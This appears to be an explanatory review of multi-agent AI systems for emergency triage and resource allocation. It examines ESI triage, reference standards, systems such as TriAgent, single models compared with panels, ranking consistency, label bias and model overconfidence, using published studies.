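# Reliability and oversight of multi-agent AI systems in clinical triage and resource allocation

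## Triage, scarce resources and the proposed teams of AI agents

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments do it on arrival because patients often come in faster than staff can see them, and a plain queue would leave someone with a heart attack waiting behind someone with a sore throat. Triage doesn't add beds or staff, so a hospital also has to predict how many patients are coming and decide who gets the beds, nurses, scanners and medicines when there are not enough. These shortages occur everywhere and are worst in poorer countries.

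In the past few years researchers have proposed that teams of AI agents take on some or all of this work. An agent here is an AI model that has a task, instructions and tools, and takes several steps towards a goal. One agent might assign each patient an urgency level, another might forecast how busy the night will be, and another might propose which patient goes to which bed, with clinicians approving or overruling the result. Most of what researchers know about such teams comes from simulations, tests on old records and designs that have not been built. Nearly all of those tests compare the agents with how people do the job, so this section describes the human work first.

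### One patient and the Emergency Severity Index

In the United States, 94% of emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), the manual for the current version. The scale runs from 1 (needs immediate life-saving care) to 5 (needs no resources beyond an examination). A trained nurse assigns a level by working through up to four questions in a fixed order, and needs only one or two of them for a patient who is plainly very ill. One of the manual's example patients is a 45-year-old whose left lower leg has been painful and swollen for two days, since a 12-hour car trip. The obvious concern is a blood clot in a leg vein.

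Question A is whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention right now, such as help with breathing, a shock to the heart or a large volume of fluid into a vein. If so, the patient is assigned level 1. Diagnostic tests do not count, even urgent ones such as a brain scan for a suspected stroke. The patient with the sore leg is awake, talking and breathing normally, so the nurse moves on to the next question.

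Question B is whether the situation is high-risk. Chest pain that could be a heart attack qualifies, as does a fever in someone on chemotherapy. New confusion and severe pain or distress can also put a patient at level 2, but a high pain score alone is not enough. A patient with a broken limb that has good blood flow, for example, can wait with ice and painkillers. Our patient has none of the high-risk signs.

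For question C, the nurse estimates how many different types of resource the department will use before it can decide whether to admit the patient or send them home. Several blood tests count as one resource, and a blood test plus an X-ray counts as two. Tablets, crutches and the examination itself don't count. The patient with the swollen leg needs a blood test and a scan of the veins, and anyone who needs two or more resources is level 3. A healthy 29-year-old with painful urination needs only urine tests, which count as one resource, so they are level 4. Someone who has lost an inhaler and feels fine needs only a prescription, which doesn't count, so they are level 5.

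Question D is a safety check for every patient who reaches it. The nurse must reconsider the triage level if an adult has a heart rate above 100, takes more than 20 breaths a minute or has an oxygen saturation below 92%. The manual's patient has normal readings and stays at level 3. If the pulse were 118 and the saturation 91%, a careful nurse would probably move the patient up to level 2, because a clot might have broken loose and reached the lungs, which can be fatal.

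The ESI sets the order in which patients are seen but no deadlines, whereas its main alternatives, the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales, set a maximum waiting time for each level.

### Wrong levels, and who decides that they are wrong

Under-triage means assigning a patient a less urgent level than the reference standard, and over-triage means assigning a more urgent one. Under-triage can leave a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in the waiting room. Over-triage mostly harms other patients, by taking up a bed or a nurse that someone sicker needed.

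The reference standard is the answer that researchers choose to treat as correct. Some studies use the judgment of experts who read the case afterwards, and others use the level that the triage nurse assigned on the day. A third option is to compare the nurse's level with the care that followed. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) did this for 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. Its rules counted level 3 patients as under-triaged if they went on to need a lifesaving intervention or certain critical drugs, and level 2 or 3 patients as over-triaged if they used fewer than two types of resource. By these rules, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits, over-triaged 28.9%, and recognised 66% of the critically ill patients. Under-triage rates differed threefold between hospitals.

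Those figures depend on hindsight, because the rules define correct triage by what the patient eventually needed, even if the nurse could not have known it on arrival. About 12,000 of the under-triaged visits were level 3 patients who received concentrated glucose, the treatment for dangerously low blood sugar, and more than half of those patients took insulin or another drug that lowers blood sugar. Some of them may well have been stable on arrival and got worse while they waited, but the rules still count the nurse's decision as an error.

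Where a nurse's judgment serves as the standard, the trouble is different: nurses do not always agree with one another. Researchers usually measure this with kappa (κ), which corrects raw agreement for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

*Reliability of the emergency severity index* (Mirhaghi, Haydari and colleagues, 2015) pooled 19 studies from six countries and found a kappa of 0.791 for the ESI. Kappa measures agreement beyond what guessing would produce. For example, if two nurses assigned the same level to 85% of patients, and guessing would have given 30%, their kappa would be (0.85 − 0.30) / 0.70, or about 0.79. Individual studies ranged from 0.46 to 0.98. Experts agreed with one another more than other raters did, and agreement was better on the adult versions of the scale than on the children's versions. *TriAgent*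 (2026), a paper on a multi-agent triage system, cites the pooled value as the limit on how closely any automated system can match nurses' levels.

This limit seems more practical than strict, since a system could in principle exceed it.

Suppose each nurse assigns the correct triage level to 90% of patients and errs independently of colleagues. Two nurses would then agree on roughly 81% of patients, while a system that was always right would agree with either of them on 90%. A study that scores the system against one nurse's levels cannot distinguish its correct disagreements from its mistakes. A score far above 0.79 would be a reason to check whether the system had access to information it should not have had.

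Triage nurses can agree with one another and still be wrong, and a system trained on the levels they assign can learn their shared mistakes. Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, gave 30 written cases to 69 triage nurses in four Swiss hospitals. The nurses' agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa, and 78% of them felt confident or very confident about their answers. But the Emergency Nurses Association cites this study and one other when it warns that nurses assign the right level only 59% of the time. The association puts their accuracy on question B, which is used to identify high-risk patients, at about 43%.

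Tests of language models have two further problems. *From Triage to Discharge* (2026), a survey of language processing in emergency departments, found that most studies score triage levels as unordered categories, so they penalize rating a level 1 patient as level 5 no more than rating them as level 2. Researchers also tend to give the model notes or records that built up during the visit, which contain information nobody had when the patient arrived.

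### Triage, forecasting and allocation

The Emergency Nurses Association is firm that a triage level describes one patient and should be kept separate from the decision about who gets the next bed. In crowded departments, nurses had tended to assign levels according to how many beds were free, and colleagues sometimes pressed them to downgrade a patient for the same reason. The current version of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) drops two questions from question B partly to stop this. If a nurse marks a level 2 patient as level 3 because the department is full, the record no longer shows the shortage or that patient's claim to the next bed.

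Forecasting and allocation have different inputs and outputs again:

| Task | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | One patient's symptoms, history and vital signs | An urgency level for that patient |
| Forecasting | Past arrivals, the date and season, how full the hospital is now | Expected numbers of patients, and of the beds, staff and supplies they will need |
| Allocation | All the patients' levels and needs, the forecast, the resources on hand, and objective weights | A decision about which patients or services get what |

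Objective weights are numbers that set how much each aim, such as short waits or low overtime, counts in an allocation. Allocation differs in kind from the other tasks because it depends on these weights. A forecast of 40 arrivals can be checked by morning. But even if every triage level and the forecast are correct, a hospital with two level 2 patients and one free bed still has to choose between them, and the choice depends on what it values.

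### What makes something an agent

An ordinary prediction model, which can help with triage or forecasting, takes a fixed set of inputs, calculates once and returns a number, such as the probability that a patient will need intensive care. An agent works in a loop. *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* (Kantor, 2026) breaks the loop into steps: the agent takes in the current state, reasons about what to do next, acts through a tool or another agent, observes the result and revises its plan. For the patient with the swollen leg, a prediction model would return a risk based on whatever the nurse had typed in. An agent could detect that the oxygen reading was missing, request it and look up the patient's medicines in the hospital record before assigning a triage level.

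Definitions of an AI agent differ in their details. Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, require a large language model with a planning component, a memory and the ability to call outside tools. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* similarly distinguishes agents from systems that generate an answer in a single pass. Ardic (2026) treats memory as optional and regards human oversight as a safeguard that hospitals add, not as part of the definition of an agent.

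A multi-agent system is two or more agents that pass information or decisions to one another to produce a joint result. Kantor points out that a clinician may then be dealing with the whole system rather than any one agent in it. This affects testing, because agents that score well individually may not score well as a team.

Developers also use the word "agent" loosely. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) presents a hospital-wide platform with a "triage risk estimation agent". The model behind it is a gradient-boosted decision tree, a standard prediction method, which its developers trained and tested on synthetic emergency visits. It found 61.5% of the high-urgency patients in the test set, yet the paper calls it fit for pilot deployment. That result is for the prediction model alone, not the rest of the platform.

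### Four ways to arrange a team

In a pipeline, each agent works once and passes its output to the next. For example, an intake agent summarizes the patient's account, a triage agent reads the summary and assigns a level, a treatment agent drafts a plan from the summary and the level, and a last agent writes the handover. Njei and colleagues describe a simulated emergency department in which four agents work in sequence on triage and treatment planning, using the Korean triage scale. Pipelines are easy to follow and audit, but later agents see only what earlier ones passed on. If the intake agent leaves out a patient's long car trip, the triage agent has much less reason to suspect a blood clot.

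An orchestrator makes the order flexible. This agent reads the case, divides the work and calls the specialist agents that the case seems to need. After reading their results, it either calls more agents or assembles the answer. For example, it would request a drug-interaction check for a patient on six medicines but might not for a child with earache. *TriAgent* works this way, but sends critical patients straight to an emergency pathway. This flexibility makes the system depend on the orchestrator's choices, because a specialist agent cannot catch a problem if the orchestrator never calls it.

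In a panel, several agents work on the same case. Each agent gives its own answer, reads and criticises the others' answers, and revises its own, for one or more rounds. The discussion ends when the agents agree or a vote settles it. Among the systems that Njei and colleagues reviewed, MedARC has agents debate medical questions, with a structured summary of agreements and disagreements along the way, and the multi-agent conversation framework imitates a meeting of doctors over a hard diagnosis. A panel costs more to run because every agent handles every case. It can also end in false consensus if the other agents adopt one agent's confident answer without independently checking the evidence.

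A tiered system reserves clinicians and more expensive agents for hard cases. A small, cheap agent assesses every patient first and gives an answer with a confidence score. If the score clears a set threshold, the answer stands. Otherwise, the system escalates the case to a more capable agent and, if doubt remains, to a clinician. The threshold controls how much work reaches clinicians, so a busy department will feel pressure to lower it. The system also relies on the first agent reporting low confidence when it is wrong, because mistakes made with high confidence are not escalated.

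### A proposed team of seven for sepsis

Many designs mix these arrangements. *Multiagent AI Systems in Health Care* (2025), an article in the journal *Federal Practitioner*, describes a hypothetical example with seven agents for sepsis, which is complex to treat and has proved difficult to predict.

| Agent | What it receives | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and integration | Notes, test results, readings and orders from many sources | Clean, time-stamped data and short summaries for the other agents |
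| Diagnostic | The integrated data, including images and laboratory results | A finding of possible sepsis |
| Risk stratification | The possible sepsis case | Severity scores, and a likely course for the next 24 to 48 hours |
| Treatment recommendation | The risk assessment, guidelines, and data on similar patients | A draft plan for antibiotics, fluids and blood-pressure drugs, as orders that staff can edit |
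| Resource management | Severity, and what the hospital has available | Priorities for allocation, predicted patient flow, schedules |
| Monitoring and alert | The patient's data during treatment | Alerts when the patient worsens or fails to improve |
| Documentation and reporting | Actions, responses and outcomes | Record entries and handover summaries |

The first four agents roughly form a pipeline, and the rest run alongside it. While the treatment agent drafts a plan, the resource agent checks whether the hospital can carry it out.

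Humans are involved at several points. Stop rules halt the treatment agent when its confidence is too low or no clear course of action emerges, and a human takes over. When agents disagree by more than a set amount, the case automatically goes to human review. Every agent attaches a confidence score to its output, and a low score triggers extra checks. Entries in the patient's record need approval, with stricter requirements for more critical information. In addition to the team of seven, a quality-control agent monitors the other agents' output for anomalies, and another agent adjusts the confidence scores based on actual outcomes.

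The article gives no values for these thresholds, and a hospital would have to find them by trial. A bigger gap is that it describes a specific stop rule only for the treatment agent, although the resource agent is the one that chooses between patients. The resource agent handles both forecasting and allocation, using queueing theory (the mathematics of waiting lines) for patient flow and constraint programming (a search for plans that break none of the stated rules) for dividing resources. It ranks patients by severity, so an error in the severity score can give a bed to the wrong patient.

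### The case for using a team

Supporters of these designs expect three benefits. First, agents can specialise. In the sepsis proposal, the diagnostic agent uses a language model adapted to confirmed sepsis cases, while the treatment agent looks up current guidelines as it works. Second, working in parallel should save time. *Multiagent AI Systems in Health Care* gives the example of a patient with a suspected bowel obstruction, for whom one agent schedules the scan, another alerts the staff who will move the patient, and others notify the surgical team and reserve a bed. Third, cross-checking is supposed to catch errors, either by having several agents do the same critical task and comparing their results, or by having one agent inspect another's work.

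To support its claim of better diagnosis, the article cites a review in which AI models predicted sepsis better than standard bedside scores, but these were prediction models, so the finding does not bear on teams of agents. The studies that Njei and colleagues collected are more relevant. In these, the simulated Korean emergency department and the panel for rare diseases were both more accurate than a single agent. But the Korean test used idealised synthetic records, without the gaps and contradictions of real ones, and the system tended to rate patients as more urgent than clinicians did, which in a full department harms other patients by making them wait longer.

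Teams are also slower and more expensive than single models. In one of the reviewed systems, a single query took up to 4.7 seconds, which is tolerable for routine use but could be a problem in an emergency. Cross-checking is most useful when the agents make different errors, and Kantor warns that agents running on the same underlying model can all make the same one, much as the Swiss nurses could agree on a wrong triage level.

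### How much of this has met real patients

Njei and colleagues searched four databases up to December 7, 2025, found 1,070 records and kept 43 studies of healthcare agents, most of them published that year. The great majority of the studies tested agents in simulations or laboratories, and few were clinical pilots. They usually measured speed or diagnostic accuracy and rarely measured what happened to patients. In trials of AI help with reading nerve and muscle tests, the AI's drafts were thorough, but doctors found the system awkward and made little use of it.

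*Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) scored 49 studies from October 2023 to June 2025 against a list of 29 capabilities. About 82% had a fully implemented multi-agent design, so teams are already the normal way to build these systems, though orchestration was mostly only partly implemented. About 92% had no event-triggered activation, so the agent could not start work by itself when, for example, a worrying blood result arrived. The monitoring agent in the sepsis proposal would be of little use without this ability. About 98% had no means of detecting drift, a change in patients or data that makes a once-accurate system unreliable and that emergency departments see every winter.

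Both reviews cover systems that are now a year or more old, and the underlying models have improved a great deal since. The kind of evidence has changed less. In November 2026, Ardic still found mainly technical tests, proofs of concept and conceptual frameworks, with few prospective evaluations, in which researchers plan the test first and then follow patients as they arrive. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) had argued a month earlier, in a review in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, that such evaluations must cover the whole system, including the clinicians who use it. A test on old records can measure how often a team of agents matches the triage level the nurse assigned. But nobody acted on the agents' answers, so the test can't measure whether a nurse would have followed a wrong one or whether the right patient would have got a bed sooner.

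## Assigning urgency to patients

A triage agent has to assign a single urgency level based on a patient's account of what is wrong and a handful of measurements. Developers have done this in three ways. A language model can choose the level itself, prepare inputs for a statistical model that chooses it, or answer a guideline's questions one by one while a fixed rule turns the answers into a level. The difference matters when crediting a system's results to teamwork, because in some multi-agent systems the agents do not choose the level.

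### From the patient's words to a level

*TriAgent*, the orchestrator system from June 2026, uses a statistical model. Suppose the patient with the swollen leg arrives with a pulse of 118 and an oxygen saturation of 91%, and says the leg has hurt since a long drive and climbing stairs now leaves them breathless. An intake parser sorts this into fields for symptoms, vital signs, medicines, allergies and medical history. The orchestrator runs on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and must call the urgency module before anything else.

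In that module, a language model first summarizes the account as a chief complaint, the short phrase a nurse would write at the top of the record. A simple text classifier uses the phrase to estimate probabilities for three tiers: critical (ESI level 1), urgent (level 2) and routine (levels 3 to 5). A gradient-boosted decision tree then combines those probabilities with seven triage measurements and the patient's mode of arrival, such as by ambulance. This kind of model adds up the results of many yes-or-no splits, which suits the ESI because the ESI uses cutoffs. For example, an oxygen saturation below 92% triggers a second look. The developers leave missing measurements blank because staff often skip charting for the sickest patients, so a gap is itself a warning sign.

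The module labels a patient critical if the tree puts the probability of a critical case above 0.183. This cut-off is low, so the module flags some patients who are fairly unlikely to be critical. A hospital could raise the cut-off to get fewer false alarms but miss more critical patients, or lower it to do the reverse.

The language model also lists the dangerous diagnoses that staff need to rule out, which for this patient would include a clot in the lungs. That list shapes the treatment plan and can move a patient up to urgent but never to critical, because the developers think treating every possible diagnosis as an emergency is the main cause of over-triage.

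*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a different, guideline-based system for telephone triage that runs on GPT-5.2, a larger OpenAI model. The system takes the note that a nurse wrote during the call and picks one of 314 guidelines that telephone nurses already use. The language model then answers each of the guideline's questions with true or false. The questions run from most to least urgent, and the first "true" determines the outcome, which can be anything from an ambulance to care at home. A clinician can therefore trace any result to one question and its answer. However, the system treats anything missing from the note as absent, so if nobody recorded a patient's breathlessness, it proceeds as if the patient were breathing normally.

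Two early multi-agent systems, both from 2024, ultimately rely on general knowledge that the language model picked up in training to assign the urgency level, as Janiszewski and colleagues point out. In TriageAgent, by Lu, Ho, Ren and Wang, several agents debate the ESI level over repeated rounds, and the system weighs their answers by confidence. Han and Choi's simulated Korean emergency department, mentioned earlier, uses the Korean Triage and Acuity Scale (KTAS). Its four agents play a nurse, a physician, a pharmacist and a senior doctor, and all run on the same language model.

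### Where TriAgent's accuracy comes from

*TriAgent* reports a test of its own system on 1,000 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. The visits were chosen to make the three tiers nearly equal in size: 334 critical, 333 urgent and 333 routine. The reference standard was the level the triage nurse assigned on the day.

AI wrote the patients' accounts by turning each discharge note into a fragmentary first-person story, without the diagnosis or exact vital signs. Real patients ramble and forget things in ways that a rewritten note may not capture, and discharge notes are written with hindsight. The sample also leaned heavily towards sicker people. The hospital admitted 96.5% of them, and only five had a level below 3.

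The system found 85.0% of the critical patients and put 65.7% of all patients in the right tier. It over-triaged 22.8% and under-triaged 11.5%, nearly always by one tier. For comparison, the developers gave GPT-5-nano the same story and measurements, along with detailed ESI rules, and asked it directly for a tier. GPT-5-nano found 14.7% of the critical patients and put 43.4% of all patients in the right tier. Adding five similar past cases to the prompt did not change the share of critical patients it found, and lowered the share of patients in the right tier to 42.2%.

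The developers attribute the gap to the system's architecture, but their comparison changes two things at once. The full system adds both an orchestrator with specialist agents and a decision tree trained on 415,423 emergency visits from the same database. Without a test of the tree on its own, the comparison cannot show that the gain comes from agents conferring. There is good reason to credit the tree, since the language model's urgency estimate does not set the final tier.

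Results from an earlier version of the system suggest the same. When a physician reviewed 20 of its cases, it had caught three of the seven critical ones. The developers attribute the later rise to 85.0% to the list of dangerous diagnoses and a rule that replaced "hold until clarified" with conditional orders. But the list can raise a patient's tier only as far as urgent, and conditional orders do not affect the tier, so neither change can explain why more patients were labelled critical.

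The developers also replaced GPT-5-nano with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and accuracy and critical recall barely changed. The two versions chose the same tier for 92.3% of patients. This would fit a system in which the tree mostly determines the tier, but it is hard to reconcile with another of their tests. When they ran the system three times, all three runs agreed on the tier for only 50% of patients, so pairs of runs agreed, on average, for at most 67%. It would be strange for repeated runs of the same system to agree less often than versions using different models. Perhaps the swap test kept some inputs fixed.

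Accuracy averaged 64.4% over the three runs, with a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. The developers attribute this variation to the chief complaint, which the language model words differently each time, so the tree receives different input.

The system did not always use its faster emergency route for patients it labelled critical. The reported precision and recall imply that it labelled roughly 394 patients critical, but it sent only 216 cases down that route. Even if all 216 were truly critical, the route handled at most 65% of the truly critical patients. The emergency route took a median of 64 seconds and the full route 186 seconds, so the developers suggest using the system as a second reader shortly after a nurse triages the patient.

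### How many alarms would be true

Of the patients whom *TriAgent* labelled critical, 72% were critical by the nurse's standard. That figure depends on the test set, in which a third of patients were critical, far more than in an ordinary emergency department. The false-positive rate is more useful for applying the result to such departments. The system correctly flagged about 284 patients, so a precision of 72% implies about 110 false alarms among the 666 patients who were not critical, or roughly 17%.

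For a realistic share of critical patients, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, provide a count from the same Boston database. Nurses assigned level 1 in 3.1% of 180,057 visits. The share of alarms that would be true is then:

(recall × share critical) / (recall × share critical + false-positive rate × share not critical)

= (0.85 × 0.031) / (0.85 × 0.031 + 0.165 × 0.969) ≈ 0.14

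In a department with 1,000 patients, 31 would be critical. The system would flag 26 of them and miss five. It would also flag about 160 patients who were not critical, so roughly one alarm in seven would be correct.

This estimate could be too pessimistic for two reasons. Pokharel and colleagues counted only visits with complete measurements, and staff often skip measurements for the sickest patients, so the real share of level 1 patients may be higher. If it were 6%, about one alarm in four would be true. The test set also had too many level 2 patients, who are probably the easiest to mistake for level 1. They made up half of its non-critical patients, compared with about a third in the full Boston data. Even if every false alarm came from level 2 patients, a realistic mix of levels would raise the share of true alarms to only about one in five.

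Some of those false alarms would do little harm, because a level 2 patient needs to be seen quickly anyway. But staff would soon start ignoring a system that marks nearly a fifth of arrivals as needing immediate life-saving care. Raising the cut-off would reduce the alarms, but the system would then miss more critical patients.

The 85.0% and the 66% of critically ill patients whom nurses recognised in the large Californian study measure different things. The Californian researchers judged nurses by the care that patients went on to need, whereas *TriAgent* had to reproduce the nurses' own labels.

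### Panels against a single model

*Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) makes the kind of comparison that *TriAgent* lacks. Three of the four people who developed TriageAgent worked on the study, so the team had no obvious reason to judge panels harshly.

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. They trained it further on summaries of about 117,000 visits to one children's hospital, paired with the urgency levels nurses had assigned, and then tested it on 353 visits with unusually complete notes. The test contained no level 1 patients, who mostly bypass ordinary triage.

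Each panel consisted of copies of the trained model with different roles. One agent had to avoid under-triage, another had to follow the ESI rules strictly, and a third had to estimate the resources the patient would need. The larger panels added an agent that looked for abnormal vital signs and other danger signs. In the one-round version, the agents voted independently, and ties went to the more urgent level. In the two-round version, they read each other's reasons and could change their answers before voting.

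| Arrangement | Disagreed with the nurse | Under-triage | Over-triage | Seconds per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trained model | 25.85% | 13.35% | 12.50% | 0.15 |
| Three agents, one round | 33.24% | 25.00% | 8.24% | 49.66 |
| Four agents, one round | 33.24% | 25.00% | 8.24% | 56.22 |
| Three agents, two rounds | 43.75% | 16.76% | 26.99% | 21.42 |
| Four agents, two rounds | 43.47% | 16.76% | 26.70% | 28.32 |

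Every panel did worse than the single model. Voting without discussion nearly doubled under-triage, even though one agent had instructions to prevent it. With discussion, the panels instead over-triaged at more than twice the single model's rate. Adding a fourth agent made almost no difference. The panels may have done worse because the extra training had taught the model to assign a triage level directly from a summary, and the role instructions interfered with that.

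Training on the hospital's own records seems to have mattered much more than the number of agents. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-7B disagreed with the nurses on 51.70% of patients. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model that had no such training, disagreed on 56.98%. Two older methods trained on the hospital's data did better than all four panels. A fine-tuned BERT text model disagreed on 29.26% of patients, and a random forest (a standard prediction method) disagreed on 32.95%.

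The nurses' levels are an unreliable standard, since physicians who reviewed the first 100 test cases agreed with the nurse on 74. Some of the panels' extra disagreements could therefore have been corrections, and the single model had the advantage of training on the habits of the same hospital's nurses. Still, the two-round panels disagreed with the nurses on over 60 more patients than the single model did, and it would be surprising if most of those disagreements were improvements. The result also applies only to panels of one small model. Panels of larger models, or of models that make different mistakes, might do better.

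### From levels to a queue

Even if every patient were assigned the correct triage level, many would be tied. In the Boston data that Pokharel and colleagues used, 54.9% of visits were level 3. A department still has to decide which of these patients to see first. One option is to show a language model two patients at a time, ask which is more urgent, and build a queue from the answers.

When a model compares patients two at a time, its choices may contradict each other. For example, a model might put a patient with chest pain ahead of one who has a fever during chemotherapy, and the patient with the fever ahead of one who has suddenly become confused, but then put the confused patient ahead of the one with chest pain. No queue can satisfy all three choices. Software can still produce a queue, but each patient's place will depend on how the software happens to resolve the contradiction.

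Pokharel and colleagues measured this with the coefficient of consistency, which dates from 1940:

ζ = 1 − (number of three-patient loops) / (largest possible number of loops)

A ζ of 1 means no loops, and coin flips would give a ζ close to 0 in a large group. The share of loops in the table is calculated from ζ. Three small open models compared a random 40% of all possible pairs among 500 patients from the Boston database. They then repeated this with a fresh random sample of pairs. Kendall's τ measures how well the two resulting queues match, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

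| Model | Consistency (ζ) | Groups of three that form a loop | Match between two queues (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.900 | about 1 in 40 | 0.895 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.839 | about 1 in 25 | 0.896 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.819 | about 1 in 22 | 0.897 |

A τ of about 0.90 means that roughly one pair of patients in 20 swapped places between the two queues. The paper ranks Qwen best on this measure, but for these patients the differences between models are too small to matter. The models differ more in consistency. Qwen's queue was about as stable as Llama's, but Qwen gave contradictory answers almost twice as often, so a hospital should check both measures.

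The harm a loop does depends on which patients are in it. Three patients with minor injuries can be treated in almost any order, but a loop that includes someone with a heart attack is more dangerous. The paper gives one overall rate for each model and doesn't separate these two kinds of loop.

Pokharel and colleagues argue that the contradictions are not confined to close calls. They point out that the loop rate stayed the same as they enlarged the group, whereas it falls in a standard model of noisy choices. But they drew the smaller groups at random from the same patients, and random subgroups have the same loop rate on average as the whole group, so the rate would have stayed steady whatever caused the loops.

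A model can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, one that always put the older patient first would score a perfect 1. The measure works best as a quick screening test, as the paper recommends. A hospital can take 30 patients, have the model compare all 435 pairs, and count the loops. Many loops mean the judgments themselves conflict, so collecting more comparisons won't help. If there are few loops but the queue still changes from run to run, more comparisons should steady it.

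### Labels in the record

Pairwise choices also let researchers test whether one phrase in a record can change a patient's place. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) announced a study of this kind by Philip Jarrett and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*. They used emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center to pair patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. Their reference standard is better than that of most triage studies because it is based on what happened to the patient rather than a nurse's label.

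Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that models given neutral summaries picked the patient who later deteriorated much more often than chance would predict. The researchers then added a single detail to that patient's summary and asked again, making 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the choice against them in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor label did some harm in every model and at both hospitals.

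A history of frequent visits might carry some real information about risk, so those figures alone do not prove prejudice. The wording test is more convincing because it described the same background in both neutral terms, such as an established patient with several chronic conditions, and stigmatising ones. The stigmatising version always did more damage, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. In a multi-agent system, the intake agent often chooses this wording.

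The 9.4% and 9.5% are the worst results across models and hospitals, and results varied widely between models. The pairs were also close calls by design, where a small nudge is most likely to change the answer. The same phrase would probably change fewer decisions in a real waiting room, where many patients differ plainly in urgency.

Race, language and insurance status did not cause consistent harmful shifts, which differs from some earlier work. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models handled missing data and unfamiliar patient groups better than conventional machine learning, but it also reported bias across combinations of sex and race. Jarrett's team concluded that bias depends on the model, and that a hospital should test the particular tool it plans to use against its own past patients' outcomes.

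### Written cases and real records

Published accuracy figures for AI triage range from about 40% to 98%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the test cases. Janiszewski and colleagues show this in a single paper. Their guideline-based system gave the right outcome in 95% of 566 written scenarios, while GPT-5.2 without the guidelines did so in 47%, mostly because it sent people to more urgent care than they needed. On a subset of 50 scenarios, the guideline-based system scored 98% and a panel of five expert nurses scored 94.4%.

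The publisher of the guidelines had written each of those scenarios to test one guideline question. On two sets of written cases from other sources, the system got 41% of 43 cases and 58% of 37 cases right. Clinical experts judged that those cases contained too little information to settle without asking the patient more questions. That is a fair defence of the system's reasoning, but callers often leave out details, and a nurse on the telephone can ask for them. The high scores on the publisher's scenarios show that the system follows its guidelines reliably when the note contains everything it needs.

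Most of the improvement came from giving the model the right guideline. When the researchers pasted its text into the prompt and let GPT-5.2 choose an outcome directly, accuracy rose to 90%. Making the model answer every question in order added the last five points. Guidelines do not help every model. When Aljohani and colleagues supplied passages from the ESI handbook, GPT-4o's disagreement with the nurses fell from 56.98% to 48.15%, but their own trained model's disagreement rose from 25.85% to 66.19%.

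The mix of cases can also inflate a score. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026), six models were 89.11% accurate overall on 50 written cases. Half of those patients needed immediate emergency care, so a program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%. The models were less accurate at separating patients who needed a routine appointment from those who could stay at home.

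The figures are lower for real records. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 assign levels for 10,030 visits from the Boston database. It matched the nurse's level in 57.5% of them, over-triaged 29.5% and under-triaged 13.1%. The errors were worst for the most urgent patients. The model gave 67.1% of level 1 patients a less urgent level, almost always level 2, which carries high priority but not an immediate response.

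The model received no vital signs because the researchers were testing tools for patients to use before they reach hospital. The nurses had taken those measurements and could see the patient, so a mismatch is not always the model's mistake. All of the patients were later admitted, and only 43 were level 4 or 5, so the study provides little evidence about whether the model could safely advise someone to stay at home.

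Heerschap and colleagues tested a second tool, in which a statistical model set the level from the patient's age, sex, complaint, medical history and yes-or-no symptoms. It matched the nurse in only 42.8% of visits and under-triaged 29.8%, even though the researchers scored it on the same records they had used to build it, which should have raised its accuracy. The statistical model in *TriAgent*, which did far better than the language model, was a tree that used measured vital signs. Heerschap's tool did not use them, and the comparison suggests that the inputs to such a model matter a great deal.

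A hospital that tested only for consistency would have chosen the statistical tool, even though it was the worse of the two. Over 20 runs of 40 written cases, the statistical tool gave each case the same urgency level every time, while GPT-5.2 gave its most common answer in 85% of runs on average.

In a smaller exercise, the researchers simulated four patients with a clot in the lungs, which the patient with the swollen leg might have, and ran each case 20 times. GPT-5.2 named the clot as its main diagnosis in 44 of the 80 runs. The urgency level it assigned most often to each patient matched the reference level for one of the four. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they illustrate how a tool can identify the right disease and still assign the wrong urgency, or miss the disease and assign the right urgency.

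*Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) has the most realistic mix of patients. It includes every adult who walked into one German emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024, 16,107 visits in all, with the vital signs recorded at triage. The models' agreement with the nurses ranged from 0.18 to 0.75 on a weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than near misses. Only a prompt that took the model through triage step by step reached the top of that range, close to the figures reported for human raters. How the researchers structured the task seemed to matter more than the model's size or design.

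Most of the models were also overconfident. The average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy ranged from about 10 to 36 percentage points. At the upper end, answers given with 90% confidence might be right only slightly more than half the time. A tiered system built on such a model would fail to escalate many of the model's mistakes. Answers also varied between repeated runs in 23% of the cases the researchers checked.

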